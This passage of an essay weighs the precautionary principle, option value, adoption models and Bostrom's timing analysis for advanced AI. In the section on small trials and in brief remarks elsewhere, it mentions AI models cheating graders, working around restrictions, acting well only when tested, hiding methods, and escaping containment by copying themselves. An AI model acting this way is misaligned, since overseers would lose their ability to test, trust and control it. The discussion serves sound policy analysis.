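Someone might defend unrestricted AI development as a precaution against pandemics by choosing a standard of evidence that pandemics meet and AI catastrophe does not, such as "this has happened before". Steel's procedure rules this out if a less demanding standard already gives consistent advice. Steel defends the preference for low standards by arguing that, historically, long delays in responding to warnings have been a more common and serious error than excessive precaution. But as with reactors and nuclear tests, the examples people remember may not be typical.

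A moratorium that passes the consistency test can still fail on efficiency. Developing AI in stages, with containment, would be the better precaution if it met the same safety target at a lower cost, but it would not meet that target if the AI could hide its dangers and escape containment.

### Does repeated risk lead to ruin?

Some people think irreversible dangers deserve special treatment because small risks add up. If an activity has a 1% chance of ending in ruin each time, the chance of surviving 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving 500 is below 1%. People can make up for an ordinary loss in later rounds, but not for ruin. Nassim Nicholas Taleb and colleagues therefore argued in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) that societies should refuse even small risks of ruin.

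This arithmetic assumes that every round carries a new and independent risk of the same size. Suppose instead that a technology is either always fatal or always harmless, and that 1% is the probability that it is fatal. Surviving the first round would show that it is harmless, so the total risk over 100 rounds would still be 1%. If people instead learned enough after each round to halve the risk of the next, the total risk would never exceed about 2%, however many rounds followed.

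Advanced AI may not follow either reassuring pattern. Each more capable model can have new abilities, so the fact that people used earlier models and survived is limited evidence that the next one is safe. The risk from each new model could rise even as developers learn.

A regulator who considers one model at a time may miss the accumulated risk. Vredenburgh makes this point in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), drawing on an argument from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Suppose each of 100 releases adds a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and the regulator intervenes only when a release adds at least 1%. Every release passes, but the total risk is about 9.5%. The precautionary principle does not specify whether to judge one release or the whole series, and the two approaches can lead to opposite decisions.

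Vredenburgh also describes harm that builds up as many AI systems spread through connected institutions. Banks can run down their cash reserves for years while borrowing from one another when they run short. Once reserves fall low enough, a shock the system would previously have absorbed can cause a crisis. Regulators who wait for a warning accident may not get one, so Vredenburgh recommends testing the resilience of the whole system.

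### Can the expected loss be infinite?

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published a different argument for special treatment, the "dismal theorem", in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. It concerns *fat-tailed* distributions, in which the probability of ever more extreme outcomes falls slowly. In outline, the theorem works like this:

1. People do not know how widely future outcomes can vary, and have only limited data from which to estimate it.
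2. They must therefore allow for the possibility that the spread is much wider than it looks. Averaging over all the possible spreads produces a fat tail.
3. As people become poorer, each remaining dollar matters more to them.
4. If the value of a dollar rises faster than the probability of such poverty falls, each worse outcome adds more to the expected loss than the one before, and the total has no limit.

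Suppose a dollar becomes four times as valuable whenever income halves. The expected value of an extra future dollar stays finite if each further halving of income is eventually less than a quarter as likely as the last. A bell curve of known width for income growth meets this condition. Weitzman's fat-tailed curve does not, because far enough along the tail, each further halving is almost as likely as the previous one. Under that curve, the amount society should pay now for a little extra future income would be unlimited. More data help, but no finite amount removes the problem.

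Weitzman did not recommend unlimited spending. Any limit on how bad things can get makes the total finite, but the answer may then depend heavily on where the analyst sets the limit.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under two special assumptions, that the tail is fat enough and that the value of each remaining dollar rises without limit as income approaches zero. He pointed out that a society with such preferences would pay an unlimited amount to remove an infinitesimal chance of losing everything. But people accept small risks of death for modest benefits whenever they drive. If either assumption fails, the expected loss can be finite and ordinary analysis can continue.

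The theorem helps less with extinction than it may seem to. If extinction is a very large but finite loss, the expected loss is its size multiplied by its probability, so people still need the probability. If extinction is an infinite loss, every option that carries any chance of it is infinitely bad, including halting AI, because a pandemic or an asteroid could still kill everyone. Treating the loss as infinite therefore leads back to the paralysis Sunstein described.

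Weitzman's argument is more useful as a warning against leaving extreme outcomes out of a calculation. Farber's *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022) likewise warns that ignoring catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate could seriously skew a government's cost-benefit analysis. It gives runaway AI as an example.

### Should regulators act on unquantified risks?

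In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that governments should regulate AI even without precise probabilities, as they already do with pandemics, climate change and genetic modification. Tokson, a law professor, also thinks that experts' estimates of extinction from AI have some basis. Forecasters can look at how far machines already exceed people at particular tasks, how often existing AI departs from its makers' aims, and how often more capable species have driven others extinct. They can then multiply the probabilities of the separate steps that would lead to catastrophe, as Carlsmith did. Where a technology carries a serious risk of catastrophe, Tokson recommends maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

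Tokson argues persuasively that a lack of precise figures should not by itself prevent regulation. The analogies are weaker evidence for any particular probability, because people can reasonably choose other comparisons. Maximin also leads to a stronger conclusion than Tokson's. In the earlier example it led to a halt, but Tokson supports the California bill's basic safety requirements as a small step in the right direction. Tokson also accepts that regulation would be unjustified if policymakers judged that the benefits it prevented probably outweighed the harms, but maximin does not allow for that judgement.

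Druzin and colleagues argue that governments have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, based on the right to life and on precaution as a general principle of international law. Precaution's legal status is disputed. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. Even if the duty exists, governments still need a way to choose between testing, licensing and a moratorium.

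A recent argument against precaution concerns the danger that people might harm AI systems, rather than be harmed by them. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) examines the proposal to protect any AI whose probability of being sentient exceeds some threshold. Nobody can confidently apply this rule if it is unclear which side of the threshold an AI is on. The same objection applies to a rule that restricts AI once the probability that it will cause a catastrophe reaches, say, 1%. But such a rule still works when every reasonable estimate is on the same side of the threshold. Steel's approach also allows standards based on evidence, such as an experiment that demonstrates one step of a feared mechanism, which people can check without agreeing on a probability.

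Other critics would rely more on dealing with harm after it occurs. AEI's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* favours rules for particular uses of AI, along with ways to redress harm. This approach suits the harm done by a faulty hiring program, whose victims can be compensated, but it does not suit the risk of extinction.

### What makes a precaution decisive?

Precaution narrows the choice when these conditions hold:

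- The feared harm is much worse than any harm the precaution could plausibly cause.
- The evidence for the feared harm meets a standard that people have stated openly, and no comparable harm from the precaution meets it.
- The precaution reduces the danger instead of moving it elsewhere.
- People judge the whole series of decisions when small risks accumulate.
- No cheaper measure would achieve the same safety target.

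Precaution would probably have given usable advice before the Castle Bravo test, which was to evacuate the atolls near Bikini. The planners knew that large explosions produced fallout, and a temporary evacuation would have been far less harmful than the radiation. They could have justified the evacuation without estimating the probability that the fallout would reach anyone.

*Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock 2026) discusses a proposal for governments to build the capacity to deal with transformative AI while its risks remain deeply uncertain. Hiring experts for this purpose is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so almost any version of the precautionary principle can recommend it without also forbidding it. A moratorium has to meet a higher standard, because it could lead to many deaths and some developers might evade it. Whether it meets that standard depends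 on how long it lasts, how widely governments enforce it, and what people could learn in the meantime.

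## Is it better to learn by waiting or by trying?

A pause in developing AI would be worth more if people learned about its dangers in the meantime. People can learn about a technology's dangers by waiting, which means gaining knowledge without extending the technology's use, or by doing, which means developing or using it and seeing what happens. Waiting postpones the benefits, while using the technology can cause the harm that people wanted to find out about. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, at first in connection with wild land.

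### What is it worth to keep a choice open?

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered decisions to develop natural areas before anyone knows how valuable they will turn out to be. The economist Claude Henry studied the same kind of problem that year. People who leave a valley wild can still build on it later, but once they build, they cannot get the wilderness back. *Option value* is the benefit of keeping the choice open until more is known. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, an irreversible action and a chance to learn.

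Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, define it like this:

Option value = value of waiting if people will learn more − value of waiting if they won't

Suppose a new technology has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, it pays 20 to a society that adopts it now, or 10 to one that adopts it in the next period. If it is dangerous, full adoption loses 300 and nobody can undo it. On these invented figures, adopting now is worth:

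0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 300 = 19 − 15 = 4

Now suppose the truth will come out by the next period whatever people do. Society can wait, adopt the technology if it is safe, and reject it otherwise:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5

If people learn the truth while they wait, waiting halves the benefit but removes the entire expected loss, so it is worth 9.5. If they learn nothing, waiting and then adopting is worth 9.5 − 15 = −5.5, so they should reject the technology, which is worth 0. The option value is therefore 9.5 − 0 = 9.5. An analyst who forgets that the truth will emerge compares adopting now, worth 4, with rejecting the technology, worth 0, and wrongly recommends adopting.

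Option value is different from the advantage of waiting over adopting now, which here is 9.5 − 4 = 5.5. Fisher and Hanemann wrote partly to correct an economist who had confused the two. Unlike option value, the advantage of waiting can be negative. If the chance of danger is only 1%, the option value is still positive, at 3, but adopting now is worth 16.8 and waiting for the truth is worth 9.9, so society should adopt now. With these payoffs, waiting is better only if the chance of danger is above about 3.2%.

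Henry's result implies that people who expect to know more later should commit themselves less today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested this in an experiment and found strong support for it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that, in theory, the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

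Evidence that arrives during a delay is seldom conclusive. Let h be the chance that a real danger stays hidden throughout the delay, and suppose society adopts the technology if it gets no warning. Waiting is then worth 9.5 − 15h, which falls below 4 once h exceeds about 37%. So in this example the delay is worthwhile only if it would expose a real danger at least 63% of the time.

### When does a trial do better?

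A trial may provide the evidence when time alone does not. Suppose society adopts the technology at 5% of full scale, gains and losses are proportional to scale, and the trial reveals the truth. If the technology is safe, the trial earns 5% of 20, and expanding to the other 95% in the next period earns 95% of 10, which makes 10.5 in total. If it is dangerous, the trial loses 5% of 300, or 15, and society stops there. The plan is worth:

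0.95 × 10.5 − 0.05 × 15 ≈ 9.2

This is slightly less than 9.5, so a society that would learn the truth anyway should skip the trial. If it can learn the truth only by using the technology, the trial is far better than adopting everything now.

| Plan | What people learn before full adoption | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully now | Nothing | 4 |
| Wait, then adopt if safe | The truth | 9.5 |
| Wait, then adopt anyway | Nothing | −5.5 |
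| Run a 5% trial, then expand if safe | The truth | 9.2 |
| Run a 5% trial, then expand anyway | Nothing | −5.0 |

A trial has no advantage if the danger shows only at full scale. A clean result is then no evidence of safety, and a society that expands because of it is in the last row of the table and would have done better to adopt at once. When a society can learn nothing from waiting or from a trial, it has no reason to adopt later instead of now, so the choice is between now and never. With these payoffs, never adopting is better if the chance of danger is above 6.25%.

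A trial can also fail because the harm doesn't stay small, so a useful trial has to contain the danger as well as expose it. An experiment with a dangerous virus in a single laboratory could start a pandemic. If the 5% trial could by itself cause the full loss of 300, it would be worth about −5.0, even though it would reveal the truth perfectly.

People sometimes have to use a technology to learn about it, but not always. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil companies off California, which have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. But biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. Fisher and Hanemann thought that research resolved most uncertainty about environmental damage better than development did, though they accepted that the case for some development is stronger when only development produces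 the information. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the usual reason for holding back can disappear if people learn only by committing themselves, and illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms.

### What if time does the teaching?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply learning by waiting to technologies such as generative AI. In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster. If it does, the disaster arrives at a constant *hazard rate*, the chance per year that it happens given that it has not happened yet. Every sector using the technology at that point suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors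 cannot switch back to the old one.

Each year without a disaster makes one less likely to be coming. Acemoglu and Lensman's version of Bayes' rule is:

Odds of a disaster after t years = starting odds × e^(−λt)

where λ is the hazard rate. In their numerical example, the starting probability is 20% and λ is 5% a year. After 20 quiet years the probability has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%.

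A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain this year exceeds the expected cost of getting stuck:

Extra output now > probability of a disaster × hazard rate × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss if stuck

The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first, and others should follow as the probability of disaster falls. Under reasonable conditions, adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe.

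Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. A technology that improves faster does more damage if it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. Their two examples discount future output by 4% a year. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, a lasting loss counts for about 71 times its first-year size. If it grows by 3.8%, the same loss counts for 500 times. Full adoption should take about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one. But their formula implies that the faster-growing technology should get its first users sooner, after roughly 9 years instead of 18, because its productivity advantage over the old technology grows more quickly. The extra caution applies later, to adoption in the more dangerous sectors.

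These dates depend on figures that nobody knows well, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge. They assumed that half the sectors would be unable to switch back and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output, which is a different kind of loss from extinction.

The assumption about learning matters even more. In the model, years without a disaster are equally reassuring whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before its full rollout. That is plausible for AI-written disinformation but much less so for superintelligence, because years in which nobody has built such a system provide almost no evidence about what it would do. A long wait would help only if research produced that evidence in the meantime.

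### What if only use teaches?

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces this assumption with learning by doing. The model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the probability that the harm appears in the first period equals the share of full adoption reached in that period, so it ranges from zero with no adoption to one with full adoption.

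Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 40. If the chance that it is harmful is 28%, one period of full use has an expected value of 10 − 0.28 × 40 = −1.2. People who could learn nothing from using it should not adopt it. But if they adopt it fully and can reverse the decision, they will know by the second period whether it is harmful. They then have a 72% chance of earning 10 and can otherwise stop. The expected total is −1.2 + 7.2 = 6 (ignoring discounting), so they should accept an expected short-term loss to learn.

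If nobody can reverse adoption, full use is worth −1.2 in each period, or −2.4 in all, but starting at about 43% of full scale is still worth slightly more than nothing. If the chance of harm falls to 20%, people who couldn't learn would adopt fully, but people who could learn should hold back about a third at first. The table gives Gans's general results relative to a world where nobody learns. In it, optimists expect the benefits of use to exceed the harm, and pessimists expect the reverse. "Laboratory learning" is Gans's name for learning that doesn't depend on how many people use AI.

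| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning by doing** | Go faster | Optimists go slower, some pessimists go faster |
| **Laboratory learning** | No change | Optimists go slower, pessimists don't change |

Gans reaches a different conclusion from Acemoglu and Lensman mainly because he makes a different assumption about how people learn. Neither assumption is right for every harm. Gans points out that laboratory tests can identify a technology's direct effects but not the effects of people adjusting to it. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once everyone uses it. AI might demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, or help them by providing personal tutoring, and a brief experiment could miss either effect.

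However, learning by doing does not always justify a small trial. If the chance of detecting harm equals the share of adoption, a 5% trial has only a 5% chance of exposing the danger. Under that assumption, the best first step in the earlier example is to adopt the technology at about 82% of full scale, which is worth 4.5, only slightly more than the 4 from adopting it fully now. Small trials are valuable when a little use teaches a great deal, as drilling a single well can, but they can't reveal a harm that appears only when most people use a technology.

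Gans was mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. Societies can often respond to these harms after they appear. Gans also observed that fears of catastrophe mostly concern a more general kind of AI than today's. The argument for moving quickly is much weaker when the harm is irreversible, and after an extinction nobody would be left to learn from it.

### A limit on speed

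Learning by waiting and learning by trying can happen together. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. New information can come from a larger scale, the passage of time, or both, since some side effects appear only after a technology has been in use for long enough. The company may know more than the regulator. It also takes more risk than society would want, because it bears only part of the harm or receives a large share of the gains.

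In the earlier example, suppose the company would bear only 30 of the 300 loss. For the company, adopting now is worth 19 − 1.5 = 17.5, and waiting for the truth is worth 9.5. So it would adopt at once, even though society would do better to wait or run a trial.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit:

1. The regulator works out how it would scale the technology if it were in charge, using only what it knows itself.
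2. It makes that path the maximum. The company may go more slowly without any penalty, but may not go faster.
3. The regulator updates the maximum as evidence arrives.

In the example, if the 5% trial reveals whether the technology is safe, the limit is 5% in the first period. It then rises to 100% if the technology is safe and stays at 5% if it isn't.

They prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee across everything the company might learn and all the risk-loving preferences it might have. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than the regulator's own best path, so no rule can guarantee more than that path achieves. The harder part of the proof is showing that society never does worse than this when the company knows more. A company goes slower than the limit only if it has bad news or wants to wait for news. Because the company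 likes risk more than society does, any slower pace it chooses also benefits society.

A second theorem concerns whether the regulator would keep to its rule. A regulator might announce a tax and later prefer a different one, and a company that foresaw this could change its behaviour to influence the new tax. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both gives the best guarantee and never leaves the regulator with a reason to replace it.

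*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, explains why the limit has to be firm. In the example, the company gains from going ahead if the chance of danger is below 40%, but society gains only if it is below 6.25%. Between those figures, a company can keep scaling up in good faith against society's interest. The paper shows that a simple tax can then lead to unlimited losses in the worst case. This is most likely to matter when the harm would be sudden and extreme, such as a pandemic. Each stretch without a disaster makes the company a little more confident, and nothing corrects that confidence until a disaster happens. Space Shuttle managers gained the same kind of confidence from flights that had returned safely.

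The worst-case guarantee covers only the company's knowledge and preferences. The regulator still needs to estimate how likely the technology is to be dangerous, and to have some idea of what it will learn as time passes and use grows. A regulator who starts with a probability of 1% when 20% would have been reasonable will set the limit too high, and the guarantee does not protect against that error. The model also has only one company, which cannot break the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to enforce them. The speed limit therefore solves the problem of a company that cares too little about society's losses, but it does not make up for an immature risk theory.

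### Trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known general case for learning by doing. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the demand that people prove a technology safe before trying it. The steam engine, he argued, would never have passed a test that allowed no errors. Science advances by finding out which ideas are wrong, and technologies become safer in a similar way. Early models are unreliable, people find the faults by using them, and later models are better, so fewer trials leave more faults in place.

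Wildavsky also thought that trying to foresee every danger could make society less safe. Possible harms vastly outnumber those that have occurred, so guarding against all of them uses up resources that people would need to deal with a real surprise. Only large organisations can afford such precautions, which leaves society with fewer approaches and less chance of finding a good one. He preferred *resilience*, the ability to recover from unexpected trouble. For example, he wanted a variety of energy sources so that no single failure would be disastrous. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI 2024) drew on this work to criticise California's vetoed AI safety bill, objecting that it relied on a government committee to choose the right safety measures.

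One objection to learning by trying is that people must survive their errors to learn from them. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) agree that people usually have to learn from mistakes when problems are complex, but they describe four features that make this unpromising for some technologies. A trial may affect the whole world, so that one error is a catastrophe. Its effects may be irreversible. The evidence may come too late, as with the pesticide DDT, whose harmful effects took about 25 years to establish. And there may be too many possible hazards to monitor.

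The larger the possible loss, the better the evidence must be. If the dangerous technology in the example caused a loss of 300,000 instead of 300, waiting would be better than rejecting it only if waiting revealed a real danger more than 99.9% of the time. A 5% trial would risk losing 15,000, for an average gain of about 10 if the technology was safe. People would need a far smaller trial or a different way of learning.

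Wildavsky accepted much of this. A year before the letter, Wildavsky and Weiner wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that where the slightest error could spread and cause catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky also agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he thinks resilience is usually better. So he and his critics disagree less about the principle than about which technologies it applies to. People can reasonably follow Wildavsky on AI if they expect its first serious failures to resemble burst boilers, but not if they think humanity might not recover from a superintelligence's first serious failure. His argument gives the second group no reason to change their minds.

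Wildavsky's preference for variety also gives less support to rapid AI development than it first appears to. He wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry, and many AI services already depend on the same few models. Gans likewise recommends funding neglected ways of building AI, because the leading approach may be too entrenched to replace by the time a harm appears.

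Morone and Woodhouse found that American regulators had often avoided the choice between waiting for errors and banning the trial. The regulators tested for dangers deliberately, limited the damage a mistake could do, and were cautious while much was unknown. The recombinant DNA researchers' test on mice, for example, produced evidence that neither a longer pause nor an ordinary release would have produced as safely. It worked because the researchers knew what kind of harm they were looking for and could keep it inside the building.

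### Which AI dangers would a small trial reveal?

The scale of an AI system includes both how many people use it and how capable it is, and developers can limit the number of users while making the system much more capable. A product trial that gives a powerful new model to only a thousand people is small, but it may still test a new ability at full scale.

Some dangers do show up even when a technology has few users. Models that cheat their graders or work around restrictions often do so in ordinary tests. These failures are common enough for researchers to find, and so far any harm has been small enough to recover from. For dangers like these, a trial comes close to the favourable case in the example.

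Rare failures are harder to find. If a model does something seriously harmful once in 10,000 uses, a trial of 1,000 uses has less than a 10% chance of showing it. A trial needs about 30,000 uses to have a 95% chance. At a hundred million uses a day, the same model would fail 10,000 times a day. Developers can improve the odds by searching for situations that provoke the failure, but only if they have some idea of what to look for.

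Other harms depend on widespread use. A trial in one bank would not show what happens when every bank relies on the same model and they all make the same mistake. Likewise, a trial in one school would not show how employers will treat qualifications once every student uses AI. Detecting slow harms, such as people losing the skills they would need to take back control, requires a long trial as well as a large one. Evidence about these dangers comes mostly from real use, as Gans argues, so it matters a great deal whether people could still reverse course when it arrives.

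A trial can mislead people if an AI behaves well only because it is on trial, or if it hides its methods, as the agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests did. A more capable system might conceal more and leave fewer traces. A trial that found no problems would then encourage people to expand, as in the last row of the table, with more confidence than if they had run no trial.

The most dangerous case is a system capable enough to escape its containment. Limiting it to a few users, or none, would not keep the harm small, because the system could copy itself or act through the internet. Researchers can instead study weaker systems and extrapolate, but a mistaken extrapolation would matter most at the step from a controllable system to an uncontrollable one.

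Experience since 2023 shows both the value and the limits of learning by doing. In March of that year, an open letter called for AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo judged in June 2026 that the call now seems premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. The argument about learning is strong, since much of the evidence on reward-seeking and unintended actions comes from models that did not exist when the letter appeared. The argument from the lack of harm is weaker, because a good outcome doesn't show that the odds were good. In the example, adopting at once turns out well 95% of the time but is still a worse choice than waiting to learn the truth.

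## What does delay cost, and how long is it worth waiting?

People may learn more by waiting longer, but some of them will die during the wait. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence with the right aims might save most of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier writing helped make extinction from AI a subject of research, weighed those deaths against the risk of extinction in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

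Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now, and compares them to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but the disease will be fatal if untreated.

### Now or never

In the simplest case, humanity must launch superintelligence now or never. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that a successful launch would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

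(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold is that high almost entirely because of the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the risk would have to be below 33%.

A longer life expectancy does not always make a gamble attractive. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. The calculation also gives the same result for a 50% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of half of humanity, though many people would find the certain deaths much harder to justify.

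### A rule for when to launch

Waiting can be better than either choice if safety research reduces the risk in the meantime. Let p be the probability that a launch would kill everyone, and k the rate at which research reduces it. Let m0 be the hazard rate of death before launch (1/40, or 2.5% a year) and m1 the rate after a successful launch (1/1400, or 0.07% a year). Putting off the launch by a very short time, dt, has three effects on life expectancy:

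- Research reduces the risk by kp × dt. A successful launch is worth 1/m1 years, so this adds kp × dt / m1.
- People live through the delay itself, which adds dt.
- A share m0 × dt of people die during the delay. Each loses a chance of 1 − p of living another 1/m1 years, which costs m0 × (1 − p) × dt / m1.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gains exceed the cost. They are equal when kp + m1 = m0(1 − p), so people should launch once the risk has fallen to:

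p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

If the risk starts at p0, the wait lasts ln(p0/p*) / k years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If research reduces it by 10% a year, k is 0.105, the launch threshold is 18.6%, and the wait is 9.4 years. If the risk halves every year, k is 0.693, the threshold is 3.4%, and the wait is 3.9 years. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the threshold is 69%. The starting risk is already below that, so launching at once is better than waiting.

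The rule agrees with the formula in Bostrom's appendix, and the waits match the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One entry in those tables appears to be a misprint. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the table gives 14.3 years, the same as for a starting risk of 80%, but the formula gives about 31.

The wait can be short whether progress is fast or slow. Fast progress soon makes the launch fairly safe, while with slow progress people die during the wait and the risk hardly falls. The longest waits occur when the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

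### Which assumptions matter most?

Bostrom repeats the calculation with other assumptions about what people value. The table shows the best wait, in years, when the risk starts at 50%. Each column after the second keeps the changes made in the columns before it.

| Yearly fall in risk | Basic model | Future years discounted at 3% | Life after launch twice as good | Extra years worth less to those who have many |
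|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 29.1 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 9.4 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Discounting matters because most of the benefit lies centuries away. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as only about 33 years, and one of 40 years counts as 18. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%. It rises to about 72% if life after the launch would be twice as good. When the risk falls quickly, the discount rate and the quality of life after the launch hardly affect how long it is worth waiting.

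The constant death rate makes waiting look more harmful than it is. In the model, about 200 million people die in the first year. The actual number is less than a third of that, because most people alive today are fairly young and face most of their risk decades from now. The launch rule still works if m0 is the death rate at the time of launch. At the present rate of about 0.76% a year, the rule gives a wait of about 20 years instead of nine. But people alive now would age during the wait and their death rate would rise, so the best wait is probably between nine and 20 years.

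How long someone should want to wait also depends on their age. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait only about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would usually favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

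With better medicine, far fewer people could die during a long wait. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that Bostrom had modelled safety progress in detail but had given no probability that biotechnology would extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom does calculate the best pause if death rates fell to 1/1400 before the launch. In one scenario with a starting risk of 50%, it rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if people discount the future at 1.5% instead of 3%.

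### Pausing just before deployment

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have finished a system but not yet deployed it, because researchers could then test the real system and use its abilities in their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for five years after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5%. The risk at launch would still be about 26%.

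Across Bostrom's eight scenarios, the best pause from the same starting risk ranges from 3.6 months to 4.1 years. If developers could also choose how quickly to build the system, they should often build it faster. Bostrom calls building quickly and then pausing before launch "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system would normally be five years away, the best plan is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

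However, the burst of fast progress is an assumption, and it requires researchers to contain and study a superintelligence before they know it is safe. Holding a finished system must also be fairly harmless, because the model includes the danger from AI only at launch.

Another version of the model includes safety tests. A system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time, so the tests are better at identifying very dangerous systems than at confirming safe ones. Developers decide whether to launch after each result instead of fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduces the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, from 15% to 17%. The expected outcome improves in both cases because developers can launch sooner when the results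 are good and wait longer when they are bad.

### What if the rate of progress is a guess?

These calculations, except the version with tests, assume that people know the starting risk and how fast research reduces it. When the theory of a risk is immature, people know neither. Researchers can measure how often a model cheats its graders, but nobody knows how much a fall in cheating reduces the probability of extinction.

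Suppose the risk starts at 50% and nobody knows whether it will fall by 1%, 10% or 50% a year. The table shows life expectancy in years under three plans, calculated with Bostrom's basic model.

| Plan | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Wait 3.9 years | 663 | 853 | 1,231 | 916 |
| Wait 9.4 years | 612 | 910 | 1,114 | 879 |

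Someone who guesses 1% and launches at once loses 531 years of life expectancy if the true rate is 50%, while someone who guesses 50% and waits 3.9 years loses only 37 if the true rate is 1%. Waiting 3.9 years is never more than 57 years worse than the best plan in the table, so it is a robust choice here. If all three rates are equally likely, the best fixed wait is about four and a half years.

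If people could learn the rate after one year and then choose a launch date, average life expectancy would rise from 917 years to about 944, an example of option value. They would launch immediately if the rate turned out to be 1%, and otherwise keep waiting.

The result depends on the guesses in the table. Adding the possibility that the risk rises during a delay would favour an earlier launch. The starting risk is also uncertain, and it is probably linked to how fast the risk falls. If making AI safe is harder than people think, the risk is likely to be high and to fall slowly, and that combination calls for the longest wait. At a steady fall of 10% a year, someone who puts the starting risk at 5% should launch at once, but someone who puts it at 80% should wait almost 14 years.

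### Do future generations count?

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in an earlier essay, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), by counting everyone who might ever live. Humanity could spread to other stars and support far more than 10²³ lives, according to a summary in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. A delay of a few years would lose a tiny share of that future, but extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

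For this case, Damon Binder's 2021 timing model leads to a launch threshold of s / (s + k), where s is the share of the future's value lost with each year of delay, mainly because something else might destroy humanity first. The table compares the waits when the risk starts at 50% and s is 0.1% a year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait counting future generations |
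|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 170 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 8.4 years |

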